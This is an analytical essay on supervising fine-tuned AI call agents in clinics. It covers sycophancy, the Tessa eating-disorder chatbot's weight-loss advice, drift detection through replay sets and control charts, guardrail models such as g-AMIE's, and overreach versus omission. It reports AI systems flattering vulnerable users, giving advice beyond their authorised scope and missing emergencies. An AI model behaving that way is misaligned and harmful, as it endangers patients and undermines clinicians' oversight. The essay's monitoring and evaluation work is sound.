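Clinicians should be harder to flatter than ChatGPT's users. The reply is addressed to a patient, so any praise in it is for the patient rather than the clinician reviewing it. Clinicians also know more medicine than most users, are responsible for the patient, and can write a better reply instead of only rating the one they see. A model trained on their corrections is unlikely to become sycophantic towards patients merely because patients enjoy it.

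That protection disappears if the clinic also rewards the model for callers' satisfaction ratings. A caller who wants to skip a follow-up appointment will probably give "that should be fine" a higher rating than "please keep it". SSPEC's trial used satisfaction as a measure of success, which is reasonable for evaluating a service, but training a model on it is risky.

Clinicians' approval has its own biases. Like users, clinicians usually judge a reply before anyone knows the outcome, and they may prefer a draft that sounds confident or matches what they already believe. The reply also affects their own workload. Suppose a caller asks about her blood thinner, and the nurse reviewing the draft also returns calls. Approving a direct answer closes the matter in seconds, while approving "I will ask a nurse to call you" gives the nurse another call to make. A few nurses approving direct answers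 on busy afternoons could teach the model to overreach, even though they would all say the system should hand such questions off.

Targets for call length would strengthen that incentive. No study in this area has measured their effect on corrections, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. The pathologists were volunteers in an experiment and had no callers waiting.

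Staff should therefore not be under time pressure while they make the judgments that go into the training file. A clinic could give two or three nurses an afternoon a week to review a random sample of calls, and leave that time out of its call statistics. This would produce far fewer labels than logging every click during the working day, but three nurses each reviewing 12 replies an hour for four hours would get through 144 a week, or about 7,500 a year. That is more than any of the training sets in Savage and colleagues' experiments.

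## A helpline chatbot that changed after its trial, and how drift is detected

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. Tessa, a much smaller chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to the public, changed in 2022, but this came to light only in May 2023. Tessa worked by text rather than telephone, and no account of it mentions tuning on transcripts or staff corrections. But researchers had tested one version in a randomised trial, and the public later got a different one under the same name.

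### Tessa from trial to withdrawal

The version of Tessa in the trial could only send replies that people had written in advance. It led women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight short conversations. X2AI, later called Cass, supplied the software. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa's development.

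Prewritten replies can go wrong too. When Tessa asked one user what made her feel good about herself, the user answered that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa praised her for it. The team read the transcripts monthly for six months and replaced most of the cheerful replies with neutral ones. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, they found only a few minor errors.

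This review covered about 157,000 messages in at most 60 hours, or more than 40 a minute. Reviewers could go that fast partly because a scripted chatbot repeats the same lines. Correcting a script also corrects every later use of it, which isn't true of a model that writes each reply afresh.

Even this version of Tessa included an AI algorithm, so *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that it was not truly rule-based. The algorithm only judged whether a user's message was positive or negative, so that Tessa could pick a suitable script. A mistake could therefore lead Tessa to pick the wrong script, but not to make up a diet plan.

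The trial involved 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The programme reduced at-risk women's concerns about their weight and shape, according to the review of earlier chatbots in *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*.

In 2022 Cass made what its founder, Michiel Rauws, calls a "systems upgrade", which included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports what followed. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and move towards automated help, including Tessa. In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. The reply included resources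 for "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, Tessa soon told her to eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories and lose one to two pounds a week.

Psychologist Alexis Conason got the same kind of advice, according to Gizmodo. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

The weight-loss advice was overreach because NEDA's policy ruled it out and a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder. A doctor might reasonably give the same advice to someone without one.

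### Who knew about the upgrade

NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says that Cass never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she says the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws says the change was part of NEDA's contract. Both accounts could be partly true if the contract allowed upgrades in general and nobody told NEDA about this one, but neither side appears to have published the contract.

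Earlier complaints make the question harder to settle. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws says this text was prewritten, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denies that her team wrote it. A clinic can avoid this kind of dispute by recording which version of the system produced each reply and whether the words came from a script or a model.

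Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson told Michigan Public that she did not know which event he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had seen one of the new answers before May, though that person may not have known a model wrote it.

According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Thompson said that NEDA had seen nothing like this among Tessa's 5,289 users, and that Cass had reported unusual activity suggesting an attack. An attack can't be the whole explanation, because Maxwell's question was ordinary. The figure of 5,289 is weak evidence that the problem was new, since NEDA could only have seen problems in conversations that someone read. None of these accounts mentions a monthly review of transcripts after the upgrade like the one Chan and colleagues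 ran before it.

### Four sources of drift

In Tessa's case, the company running the chatbot changed it. A clinic with a tuned model also has to watch for three other sources of drift. Its callers or its own rules may change, retraining may shift the model's behaviour, and the model may behave differently late in a long call.

The model can get worse without changing its answers if callers or rules change. For example, the clinic may start prescribing a new blood thinner that none of the training calls mention, or write a protocol that makes an old answer wrong. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends distinguishing such local changes from a provider's updates, because they may need different monitoring. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but warns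 against treating this figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse.

Most experience with this kind of drift comes from models that do one task, such as predicting sepsis, and learn from a limited set of patients. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* argues that monitoring designed for these models suits language models badly. A base language model has learned from a far wider range of text, so a slightly different mix of callers should affect it less. Tuning it on one clinic's calls probably reintroduces some of the single-task models' dependence on local habits.

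Each retraining produces a new model, which can repeat errors that reviewers accepted, as in the loops described earlier. But the clinic knows when each retraining happened, so it can compare calls from before and after.

Drift within a call can't be traced to a particular date. The system prompt comes at the start, and every turn adds text that also influences the next reply, including the model's own earlier answers. Once the model has given a small piece of advice, a larger one fits the conversation better. Maxwell's conversation with Tessa followed this pattern, moving from healthy eating to calorie deficits after Maxwell asked for more.

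Persistent callers can produce a similar result even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. If the model answers a forbidden question 5% of the time and a caller asks five times, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A clinic should therefore record the turn at which each overreach happens, and test its system on long calls as well as single questions.

### Evidence that hosted models change

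The best-known evidence on provider changes comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version no longer wrote it out.

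The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was mostly a change in the default answer. Half the numbers in the test were composite, and the June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so it scored about 50%. It would have scored almost 100% on a test with only composite numbers and about 2% on one with only primes. This is another reason for a clinic to test its model both on questions the model should answer and on ones it should hand off.

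Chen and colleagues also counted code as a failure unless it ran exactly as written, so a formatting mistake could count as much as a wrong program. Their comparison may also be weak evidence about unannounced changes because, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the two versions were openly different. A customer who had chosen the March version by its date would have stayed on it after the June release.

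Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in model versions that were supposed to stay the same. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted services every hour for more than four months in 2025 and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words of a reply. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per service per year.

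All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services in the study. Two of the four services on Microsoft's Azure cloud showed a suspected change. No provider confirmed a particular change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't determine whether a change made the answers worse, or whether it came from new weights, software or hardware.

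Ristea and Mavroudis's *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) seems at first to contradict the result for OpenAI. They collected the code that OpenAI's older interface attached to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Over two months, each dated version they tested returned between 37 and 163 different codes. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 129, although Chauvin and colleagues had seen no change in its output in the second half of 2025.

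A more likely explanation than the different periods is that the code also changes with the hardware or software that runs the model. Those changes often have no visible effect on replies. The dated name therefore seems to fix the model more firmly than the hardware and software that run it. OpenAI's newer interface doesn't return the code.

Faults in how a model is run can still affect customers who have chosen a fixed version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In their own small test, the same model wrote a database function that passed every check one day and another that failed one check the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, but replies also varied between runs on the same day, so the difference could have been chance.

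### What happens when the base model retires

On Microsoft's service, a released model version keeps fixed weights until it retires, normally after 18 months. Microsoft then moves many customers to a replacement automatically. On 31 March 2026, for example, it moved users of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. A clinic can refuse the upgrade in its settings, but its system stops working on the retirement date. According to Google Cloud's terms of March 2026, Google also offers model names that always point to its newest stable version, so a clinic that wants a fixed model should avoid those names.

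No provider transfers a clinic's tuning to the new model. OpenAI will shut down tuned copies of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with the base models, on 14 January 2027. It announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although it says it usually gives at least six months' notice for generally available models. PreA used a tuned copy of GPT-4o mini. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI had already scheduled tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind SSPEC, for removal on 23 October 2026.

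Microsoft will run tuned copies of the same base model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI stops. Microsoft's existing customers can keep training it until at least April 2027.

For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises either six months' or 45 days' notice before retiring a model, depending on the model. During the notice period, a clinic can use an existing tuned model but can't start new tuning on the same base model. Requests fail after the retirement date. AWS warns that customers may lose access to a retiring model if they don't use it for 15 days, so a clinic that keeps an older tuned model as a fallback should send it some test requests every week.

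When a provider retires the base model, the clinic has to tune a different one on its saved examples and repeat its safety tests. OpenAI is closing self-serve tuning, so its customers will have to move to another provider or use a newer model with only a prompt and retrieval.

### Replaying old calls

A replay set is a fixed collection of past calls that the clinic runs through the system again and again to see whether its answers have changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference between two versions. For each stored call *x*, write *g*ₜ(*x*) for the old version's outcome, such as answering or handing off, and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) for the new version's. The drift is the share of calls on which they differ:

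D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

In a replay set of 500 calls, a new version might answer 12 that the old one handed off, and hand off 12 that the old one answered. The hand-off rate would be the same, but the two versions would differ on 24 of the 500 calls, so D would be 4.8%. A nurse could start by reading the 12 new answers. Replies also vary by chance, so the clinic should first run the old version twice to see how large D is from chance alone.

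The measure doesn't detect changes in content. If the advice changes from stopping a drug for two days in the old version to five days in the new one, both replies count as answers. Clinicians or software still have to compare the replies' content.

Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping the test cases by risk, with a separate pass mark for each group. In a replay set with 240 routine requests and 60 questions about medicines, the old version might handle 225 and 58 of them correctly, and the new one 235 and 48. Both would get 283 out of 300, but the new version would make six times as many mistakes about medicines. If the pass mark for the medicine questions were 57, the clinic would not release it.

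Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, compares tests for drift to the control samples that laboratories run to check their instruments. The proposed panel asks ChatGPT which of two things is harder, with choices that include marshmallow, steel, kindness and death. The answers were very consistent, but Harada ran the panel on ChatGPT in only one session, so the results provide a baseline but can't show whether the model drifted. A clinic would probably learn more from replaying real calls, because answers about hardness are a poor guide to what a model will tell a caller with chest pain.

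A recorded caller also can't react to a new reply. If the new version asks about bleeding where the old one booked an appointment, the caller's next line no longer makes sense. The clinic can stop each replay at the reply it wants to test or have another model play the caller, though the second option adds a source of variation.

Above all, a replay set contains only what people asked when the clinic collected it. Tessa's eight scripted conversations might all have passed a replay after the upgrade, because the trouble came from a feature that answered questions outside those conversations.

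The log-probability test that Chauvin and colleagues used can help the clinic decide when to run an extra replay. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only some services return the log probabilities. The clinic should also store its replay set itself, because a provider's testing platform may close. OpenAI scheduled its own, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026.

### Reviewing live calls with a control chart

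Clinicians have to read a random sample of live calls to find out how the system treats current callers. The sample must be random because calls flagged by an alert or a complaint show only the problems that somebody already knows how to find. A control chart then helps the clinic decide whether a bad week is due to more than chance.

Let *n* be the number of calls reviewed each week and *p* the normal share with overreach. The expected number of cases is *np*, and the usual alarm line is three standard deviations (three sigma) above it:

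np + 3√(np(1 − p))

With 200 calls a week and a normal rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is 2 + 3 × 1.41, or about 6.2, so an alarm needs seven cases. If the true rate rises to 3%, the clinic will average six cases a week, one short of an alarm. The chance of seven or more is about 0.39 each week, so detection takes an average of 1/0.39, or about 2.6, weeks.

| Calls reviewed a week | Cases needed for an alarm | Weekly chance of alarm at 3% | Average wait at 3% | False alarms at 1% |
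|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 | 0.39 | 2.5 weeks | one in about 4.5 years |
| 200, with a lower line | 5 | 0.72 | 1.4 weeks | one in about 19 weeks |
| 50 | 3 | 0.19 | 5.3 weeks | one in about 72 weeks |

Reviewing 50 calls instead of 200 roughly doubles the wait and causes more false alarms. The lower line in the middle row is two standard deviations above normal. A clinic could treat five cases as a warning that prompts a closer look and seven as a reason to suspend the system. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting separate warning and stop thresholds.

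Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the rate only doubles, to 2%, the chance of reaching seven cases in a week is about 0.11, and detection takes nine weeks on average. A clinic that keeps recalculating its normal rate from recent weeks may never find a slow rise, because the alarm line rises with it.

The waits are also averages. Even at 3%, there is an 8% chance that five weeks of reviewing 200 calls will pass without an alarm. On a line with 2,000 calls a week, about 300 callers would have received an unauthorised answer by then. For the most dangerous kinds of overreach, a single case should be enough to start an investigation.

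The clinic also needs a good estimate of the normal rate. If it reviews 200 calls a week for ten weeks, it might find 20 cases in 2,000 calls. That is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.5%.

The chart also depends on the reviewers. If they always miss half the cases, the normal rate and any rise both look half as large. Detection then takes only slightly longer, but false alarms become more frequent. The problem is worse if reviewers become less careful over time, because a fall from catching every case to catching one in three would exactly hide a rise from 1% to 3%.

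### Hand-off rates, correction rates and automated graders

Hand-off and correction rates are easy to track, because the system can count hand-offs and corrections on every call. But both rates can change when the model has not. Suppose the model hands off 90% of questions about medicines and 10% of everything else. If medicines drop from 20% of calls to 10%, the overall hand-off rate falls from 26% to 18% with no change in the model's behaviour. Counting each kind of call separately solves this if the calls are sorted correctly.

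A falling correction rate is even harder to interpret, since it may mean drafts are improving or reviewers have become complacent. A sudden rise in either rate is a good reason to read more calls, but a steady rate doesn't rule out problems.

An automated grader, usually another language model, can read every call. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calibrates one against human ratings, then uses it to track changes in hosted models. A clinic would calibrate its grader against its clinicians' judgments.

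Suppose a grader flags 90% of calls with overreach and wrongly flags 2% of the others. At a true rate of 1%, it flags 2.9% of calls, and more than two thirds of those flags are wrong. At a true rate of 3%, it flags 4.6%. The flag rate rises by a smaller factor than the true rate, but the grader checks all 2,000 calls a week instead of 200, so a three-sigma chart of its flags would give an alarm in the first week about nine times out of ten.

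The grader may drift too, especially if it is also a hosted model. If it began wrongly flagging 4% of good calls, the share of calls flagged would rise to 4.9% even if the system it was checking had not changed. Clinicians should therefore keep regrading a sample. They also need a fixed set of known overreaches to test what the grader misses, because a random sample of unflagged calls would rarely contain one.

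The methods are most useful together. If answers to the replay set change and the clinic has not retrained the model or edited its prompt, the clinic should first check the provider's side. If answers to the replay set stay steady but overreach in live calls rises, the cause is probably a change in the callers or a problem that appears late in long calls. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises finding the cause before retraining. Retraining won't fix a routing fault at the provider, and it could introduce new errors.

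### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical software that keeps changing. The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review for some changes. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make changes that follow the plan without a separate submission.

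FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA issued an earlier version on 4 December 2024 and the final one on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance makes recommendations and does not create new legal duties.

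For a call agent, a plan might allow retraining every three months on new staff corrections, with the same scope. It would specify the replay set, the pass mark for each risk group and how to return to the previous version. Moving to a new base model would be harder to plan. Microsoft names the official replacement only about 90 to 120 days before a model retires, so the maker would have to write tests for a model that nobody has chosen yet. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission.

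The guidance covers AI-enabled devices that go through one of the FDA's three main routes to market (510(k), De Novo and premarket approval). It does not say when a call agent counts as a device, which under US law depends mainly on what the software is for. An agent that only reschedules appointments and takes messages is administrative and should not count as a device. One that tells callers whether their symptoms need emergency care, or which dose to take, is much more likely to be a device. Software that drafts advice for a nurse may be exempt if the nurse can independently check the basis for it, but that exemption covers only tools for professionals, not advice given directly to patients.

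Many clinics' agents will therefore not need a plan, but a clinic can put the same terms in its contract with a vendor. The contract could list the changes the vendor may make without asking, require written notice of any others, and give the clinic time to run its replay set before those changes take effect. NEDA and Cass could at least have checked such a list for generative replies.

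## Whether overreach is the main failure

A clinic that reviews its calls only for overreach assumes that overreach is the most important failure. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a chatbot that Google researchers built around the same concern. g-AMIE asks patients about their symptoms and history but may not give them individual medical advice. It then writes a note and a draft message for a primary care doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. In the trial, actors played the patients in typed consultations, and the researchers controlled g-AMIE with prompts instead of tuning it on an institution's calls. The trial can therefore show how well a chatbot keeps to a limit, but not how fine-tuning would affect its ability to do so.

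### g-AMIE's guardrail

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as either a diagnosis based on a particular patient's symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation tailored to that patient. These recommendations may be for medicines, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes.

The researchers instructed the model that talks to the patient not to give such advice, but worried patients ask for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. They therefore added a second model, the guardrail agent, which reads every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. Its prompt contains the definition and 11 labelled examples.

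Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations to test whether a model could recognise advice. Agreement among the three was only 80%. The guardrail's underlying model was right about 96% of the time when measured against the two students who agreed most. Conversations had about 13 labelled turns on average, so if errors were independent, about 41% of conversations (1 − 0.96¹³) would contain at least one wrong judgement. Far fewer would end with advice getting through, because some errors would be false alarms and the guardrail is only a backup.

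The trial used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care doctor. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE. An independent physician then rated whether each conversation contained individual advice, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely".

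| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |

In the first row, g-AMIE and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants differ by one conversation. g-AMIE had no definite breach in 60 conversations, but its true rate could still be as high as 5%. Only one physician rated each conversation, and the students' disagreements suggest that another physician might have rated some differently.

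One of the doctors told a patient "i will order blood work" before the supervising doctor had agreed to it. The doctors had no training for the task and normally give advice for a living, so their results are weak evidence of how well doctors follow rules in general. The results still matter to a clinic that hopes to get clean training data by asking staff to keep to the machine's scope for a month and recording those calls. If its staff behaved like these doctors, more than a quarter of the recordings would contain a possible breach.

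g-AMIE had no definite breaches of the rule, but it was not thorough. Each case came with ten "red flag" questions, meant to reveal or rule out something serious. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, while the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Nobody expects a clinician to ask all ten, so not every gap was a mistake.

The limit also makes the outcome depend on the supervising doctor. These doctors accepted g-AMIE's draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent physicians judged that the doctors had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and edits made the diagnosis worse in 21.7%.

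### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a related version of AMIE with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. This version had a wider scope than g-AMIE and listed possible diagnoses at the end of the chat for patients to discuss with their doctor, so the study did not test g-AMIE's rule. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 with no medical fine-tuning and could not see patients' records.

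A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including possible clinical harm. No physician stopped a chat, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Physicians spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. The first two cases look more like omissions than overreach, though a system that is allowed to discuss diagnoses has less room to overreach.

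Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints, so it can't show how AMIE would handle the calls that worry a triage nurse most.

### The argument for overreach

The case for treating overreach as the central failure of a model tuned on staff calls has four premises:

1. Staff answer callers with a licence and a chart. The transcript contains neither, so a model that copies the answers gives them without either.
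2. Calls move from booking to symptoms without notice, so a clinic can't keep the model to safe subjects by choosing which calls it takes.
3. A fluent answer pleases the caller and looks fine to a reviewer, so neither is likely to report it.
4. A wrong answer about medicines can injure the caller and expose the clinic to a claim, while a needless hand-off costs a few minutes.

Overreach is the main failure if tuning teaches it, ordinary calls offer plenty of opportunities for it, corrections don't remove it, and its consequences are worse than those of excessive caution. Each of these four premises is at least partly right, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

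### What the missing chart does

In the invented call about the blood thinner, the nurse's reply depends on the caller's words, *x*, and on the chart, *c*. The training file contains only the words and the reply, *y*. The model with the lowest loss therefore learns an average over all the charts that callers with those words might have:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Suppose 100 callers ask the question in the same words. After checking their charts, nurses tell 60 of them to stop two days before the procedure, 25 to stop three days before, 10 to keep taking the drug and 5 to stop five days before. Every answer is right for the person who got it. A model that always gives the most likely reply will output "two days" for all 100 callers, which is wrong for 40. If it instead draws replies at random in these proportions, it will be right only 43.5% of the time on average (0.60² + 0.25²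 + 0.10² + 0.05²).

A larger archive would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Better nurses would not help either, because these nurses made no mistakes. The model also learns to sound as certain as the nurses did. Each nurse had looked at the chart and knew the answer, so none of the 100 replies contains "it depends on your kidneys".

Giving the model the chart through retrieval would supply the missing facts, but it would not authorize the model to give advice. The model would also need training examples that include the chart, or it might keep answering as it learned to without one.

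So the premise is sound, but it leads to omission as well as overreach. The nurse read the drug's name on her screen, so she never asked for it, and the model learns not to ask either. PreA's tuned copy probably lost some of its questions in a similar way. If the clinic has authorised its system to ask which drug a caller takes, a model that says "two days" without asking has both overreached and omitted a question.

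A model can also overreach without copying staff. Therabot gave medical advice that its training dialogues did not cover, and tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

### Calls that change subject

Brodeur and colleagues' study gives a little evidence of how often patients raise something unexpected. Every patient had booked with a single complaint, but two of the 114 who began the session with AMIE wanted to discuss something else, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The researchers noticed because both topics were excluded from the study. They would have had less reason to record a patient who switched between two permitted topics.

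Two in 114 is 1.8%, which would be about 35 calls a week on a line that takes 2,000. The rate on a telephone line is probably higher, because these patients had already discussed with clinic staff why they were coming. Nobody appears to have counted such changes on clinic telephone lines. The change can be gradual, as when Tessa's conversation about healthy eating ended in calorie targets.

This rules out a limit that applies only at the start of a call, such as a menu that sends appointment requests to the machine. A check on every reply, like g-AMIE's, could still work because it doesn't depend on predicting where the conversation is going.

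### Whether callers and reviewers notice

Patients seem to want the answers a limited system withholds. In the Boston study, they rated AMIE lower for involving them in treatment decisions and providing a treatment plan, both of which it had to leave to the doctor. But more than a fifth of patients chose "cannot rate" or a similar option for these questions. In the g-AMIE trial, the actors preferred g-AMIE to both groups of clinicians, although the doctors gave more advice. A polite system can evidently withhold advice and still be popular, at least with actors, who don't need the advice.

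The evidence about reviewers gives less support to the idea that overreach is the main failure. Most of the doctors in the 2025 simulation missed serious errors in AI-drafted replies, but one of those errors was an omission, a failure to act on signs of a blood clot. Omissions are also harder to find than overreach. Software can search a transcript for "stop taking" or a dose, but it can't search for a question the model never asked, so the reviewer has to work out what is missing.

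People disagree about where overreach begins. When a patient gave a blood pressure reading, g-AMIE said a more detailed log would be helpful. A nurse practitioner explained what a molar pregnancy is and said it can be associated with cancer. The raters did not class either as definite advice, but a cautious clinic might. A written scope should include such borderline examples, because reviewers who have only a definition must decide these cases themselves.

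### Omissions and missed emergencies

In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted omissions and errors separately. They gave 30 models the records of 405 patients with a cancer of the upper throat and asked the kinds of question a clinician would ask, such as which tests to do next. A language model marked the answers against 17,688 criteria written for individual patients. The marking model agreed with clinical experts about 80% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 84% of the time.

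For 29 of the 30 models, omissions were more common than errors. GPT-5.1 had the lowest omission rate, with 5.2% omissions and 3.7% errors, while the weakest model left out 42.5% of what the criteria required. The pattern depended on the task:

| Stage of care | Decisions omitted | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
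| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Staging means working out how far the cancer has spread. The models nearly always gave a stage, so when they failed, they gave the wrong one. A list of tests has no fixed length, so a model can give a sensible list and still leave out something important. Telephone calls involve both kinds of task. "How many days before?" needs a single answer, which a model may get wrong, while asking a caller about warning signs is open-ended, so a model may miss some.

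The study is limited evidence about overreach. The models answered clinicians instead of patients, and giving a wrong stage is an error, not a breach of scope. The criteria mostly list what a good answer must contain, so omissions are easy to count, but extra advice would show up mainly in separate checks for safety and unsupported claims.

Those checks show that reducing one failure can increase the other. When Zhang and colleagues included a checklist of what to cover in the question, decision scores rose in 28 of the 30 models, with a median gain of about two points across all 30. But scores for avoiding unsupported claims fell in 28 of the 30. In one case, the longer prompt led a model to recommend interrupting radiotherapy without first establishing that treatment was still under way. Telling a call agent to leave nothing out could similarly encourage it to say more than it should. Callers'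 questions are usually vague, though, and leaving the question vague lowered decision scores in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points.

Missed emergencies are the omissions a clinic has most reason to fear. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had models sort 300 messages into home care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. The four leading models recognised between 42% and 65% of the emergencies. They assigned all the emergencies they missed to review within 24 to 48 hours, which is much safer than advice to stay at home but far too slow for a stroke.

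GPT-4o-mini was the most cautious of the four. It rated 5.3% of all messages less urgent than it should have and put 98% of the urgent and emergency messages into one of the top two categories.

Only 26 of the messages were emergencies, and the researchers set the correct labels without clinicians. The models are also weaker than the best available in late 2026. But clinics often have to tune small models, so the results may be closer than they seem to what a tuned model would achieve.

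### What a needless hand-off costs

A simple way to handle uncertainty is to use two models and call in staff whenever they disagree. In Zhou and Li's simulation, this sent 32% to 43% of messages to staff. It also gave limited protection, because when the models agreed, they were right only 54% to 60% of the time, and only about a quarter of the time when both rated a message as needing review within two days.

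Hand-offs on that scale would slow care for everyone. Suppose one nurse returns calls and can handle μ an hour on average, while λ an hour arrive at random. If the lengths of the calls vary randomly too, a standard result gives the average wait as

λ / (μ(μ − λ))

With μ = 10 and λ = 8, callers wait 24 minutes on average. If a more cautious model raises λ to 9.5, the average wait rises to 114 minutes. A 19% increase in hand-offs makes the wait almost five times as long, and a chemotherapy patient with a fever may be in the queue. The nurse could take urgent calls first, but only if the system can recognise which calls are urgent.

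The argument's fourth premise therefore holds for a single hand-off but can fail for hundreds of them. Whether the system should hand off depends on the question. If a wrong answer does *h* times as much damage as a needless hand-off, the system should hand off whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/*h*. Suppose a wrong answer about a blood thinner does as much damage as 500 needless hand-offs. The model should then answer only if it would be wrong less than once in 500 times, and without the chart it was wrong 40 times in 100. If a wrong answer about parking does only as much damage as two needless hand-offs, the system should answer unless it is more likely to be wrong than right.

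### Most frequent, most harmful and hardest to detect

Omissions are probably the most common failure in systems with wide duties. A booking agent has fewer duties and must avoid more subjects, so overreach could well be more common than omission. No study has counted both kinds of failure on the phone line of a clinic that fine-tuned its own model.

The count also depends on how the clinic writes its scope. If the clinic removes the question about bleeding from the scope, failing to ask it no longer counts as an omission, even though the caller may be bleeding. A clinic should therefore also record which failures harmed callers, whatever their category.

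On a hypothetical line that has 20 cases of overreach and 160 omissions among its 2,000 weekly calls, overreach would do more total harm only if the average case were more than eight times as harmful as the average omission. That is plausible if most omissions are failures to mention parking vouchers, but much less so if they include failures to ask about chest pain. SSPEC's worst published reply, about the child who couldn't breathe, involved no overreach. The argument that overreach is the main failure is flawed because it compares overreach only with needless hand-offs, when a missed emergency can be as dangerous as bad advice.

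Omissions are also harder to detect in a transcript than overreach, as Zhang and colleagues point out for reviewers who judge only whether the suggested tests are correct. Overreach can also go unnoticed when the answer is correct, because nothing bad follows and nobody complains.

A clinic that tunes on its own calls still has good reason to watch for overreach in particular. Training on better calls should reduce omissions, because thorough nurses ask more questions, but it may increase overreach, because experienced nurses also answer more questions themselves instead of passing them on. A clinic that chose only its best calls could therefore end up with a model that oversteps more often.

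### Separate checking models

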